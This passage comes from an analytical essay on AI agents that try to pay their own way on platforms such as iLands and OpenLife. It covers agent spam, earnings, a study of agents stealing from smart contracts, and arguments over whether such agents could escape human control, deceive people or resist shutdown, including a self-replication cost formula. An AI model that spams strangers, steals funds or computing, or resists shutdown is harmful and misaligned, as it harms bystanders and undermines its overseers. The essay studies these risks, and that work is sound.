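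Tang apologized to Sebo and said that the company had found no platform instruction or human coordination behind the messages. If so, thousands of agents with similar models and the same need for income arrived at the same idea without anyone planning the spam. After the complaints, iLands added a link that lets people block all its agents, and said it was considering limits on how often they write. No one has published email counts from before and after the link was added, so its effect is unknown.

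### Customers, gifts and subsidies

The recorded money looks like this when customers' payments are kept apart from other support.

| Trial | Starting money | Running costs | Payments from customers | Who covered the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spore.fun | Raised by selling coins | Not given | None reported | Buyers of the coins |
| Automaton | Chosen by the owner | Depends on the model | None published | Owners and the founder |
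| OpenLife (sami) | $600 | About $15 a day | About $80 in 129 days | The research team |
| Shared wallet | €100 | €1.50 a day (planned) | None by early May 2026 | Apparently the owner |
| iLands | $3 to $10 | About $0.23 a day | $20 to $105 for the sales it advertises | Partly the company |

Even customers often pay these agents out of curiosity about them. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, found iLands through a post by the philosopher Henry Shevlin that had more than a million views. He paid an agent called Sarah Kelly $5 for an article about what it costs to be an agent, then $3 for a longer version. In the article, the agent distinguishes gifts, work for the platform and money from outside, and counts Bronsdon's payment as its first outside income. Sami's experience was similar. Its news summaries got three views at most, while an essay about its own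 existence got more than 200, and the books it sold were about being an AI.

This income is real but probably doesn't scale, because writing about an agent's life is interesting from one agent but spam from 77,000. Gifts scale even less well. The largest was $50,000 in Bitcoin, more than 600 times what sami earned in four months. Terminal of Truths, an earlier agent, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to send it. Hu and Rong call this an investment, though it was closer to a donation.

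### Whether theft pays better

An agent can make money without customers by stealing it. In a study published in December 2025, Anthropic measured how much agents could take from simulated copies of smart contracts. On contracts that thieves had already robbed after the models' training data ended, the models together found attacks worth $4.6 million. That total is weak evidence of how much profit an agent could make, because a thief doesn't know in advance which contracts are vulnerable.

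In a second test, closer to the thief's actual problem, the researchers ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It found two that it could rob, for a total of $3,694. The computing cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or about 6%.

This is better than sami's losses, but a small agent could not have relied on it. At $1.22 per contract, $600 pays for 492 attempts. If two contracts in 2,849 are vulnerable, the chance of finding at least one is about 29%, so about seven in ten such agents would run out of money before finding one. Thieves with more capital can survive a longer search.

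The profit also depends heavily on the price of computing. At half the cost, it would have been about $1,956, nine times as much. Models have become cheaper and much better at finding flaws since that study, which should make theft more profitable. But a contract's owner can run the same search before publishing the contract, and rival thieves can empty it first, so the number of easy targets may fall as fast as the cost. Research prototypes have also run on stolen computing, so the machines' owners pay the agent's running costs.

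### Whether such agents will escape human control

Dan Hendrycks gave the best-known argument for pessimism in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition leads companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to whichever AI systems get results. Systems that deceive people, gain influence or resist shutdown may get better results, which leads others to copy them. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection then hold, and humans gradually lose control without anyone intending it. Hendrycks did not think this was inevitable, and proposed safer design and institutions that reward cooperation.

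Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals is an objection to this argument, because humans still choose which systems to copy. Boudry repeated the comparison in 2026 in "Domesticated, not feral", a reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who answered with their warning about systems that learn to copy themselves.

The trials allow a rough test of how close such systems are. To spread without help, an agent must earn enough in its lifetime to pay its own costs and start at least one copy. If it earns r a day, spends c a day, lives for T days and needs K to start a copy, then

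(r − c) × T ≥ K.

Sami earns 62 cents a day and costs $15 a day to run, so it would have to earn 24 times as much to cover its costs. If it could run at the iLands average of 23 cents a day, it would have 39 cents left over and could save $10 for a copy in 26 days. Cheaper computing could therefore close the gap even if agents earned no more. This is still a long way from a self-sustaining population, because sami wrote its books on a much larger budget, iLands subsidizes its agents, and a hundred copies of sami would compete for the same few readers.

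The evidence on control so far mostly favors Boudry and Friederich. X can limit or suspend Spore.fun's agents, and the developers kept a switch that could shut down any of them. Hu and Rong conclude that an agent running on sealed hardware is not independent while it needs websites that people run. In OpenLife, Masumori and colleagues removed an instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation, and saw no attempts to seize resources or escape. They rightly decline to treat this as a guarantee, since they monitored the agents and could halt them at any time. A test of six agents over twelve weeks would also probably not reveal the rare failures that worry Müller and his colleagues.

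Spore.fun's agents did not have a breeder in the usual sense, though. The developers set the rule for reproduction, but thousands of traders decided which agents met it, and those traders wanted a coin they could resell and were not trying to breed a better agent. Humans can control a population in the sense that someone could stop it, even if nobody is choosing how it develops.

Domestication does even less for people outside the arrangement, including when a single owner has complete control. Suppose an owner compares two agents that sell $25 reports by email, at a cost of one cent per message. The careful agent writes to 100 well-chosen people and makes one sale, for a profit of $24. The other writes to 2,000 people and makes two sales, for a profit of $30.

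| | Careful agent | Mass mailer |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $25 | $50 |
| Cost of sending | $1 | $20 |
| Owner's profit | $24 | $30 |
| Cost to recipients, at 7 cents each | $7 | $140 |

The owner copies the mass mailer to earn an extra $6, and strangers lose an extra $133 as a result. Both agents are fully obedient, and neither has escaped human control.

A small change in the rules, such as a charge of a third of a cent per message, would reverse the owner's choice. A filter that blocked a quarter of both agents' messages would also reverse it, because the mass mailer would lose twice as much in sales as the other agent and still pay to send all 2,000 messages. Filters are more effective here than they were against older spammers, who paid almost nothing to send mail from hijacked computers.
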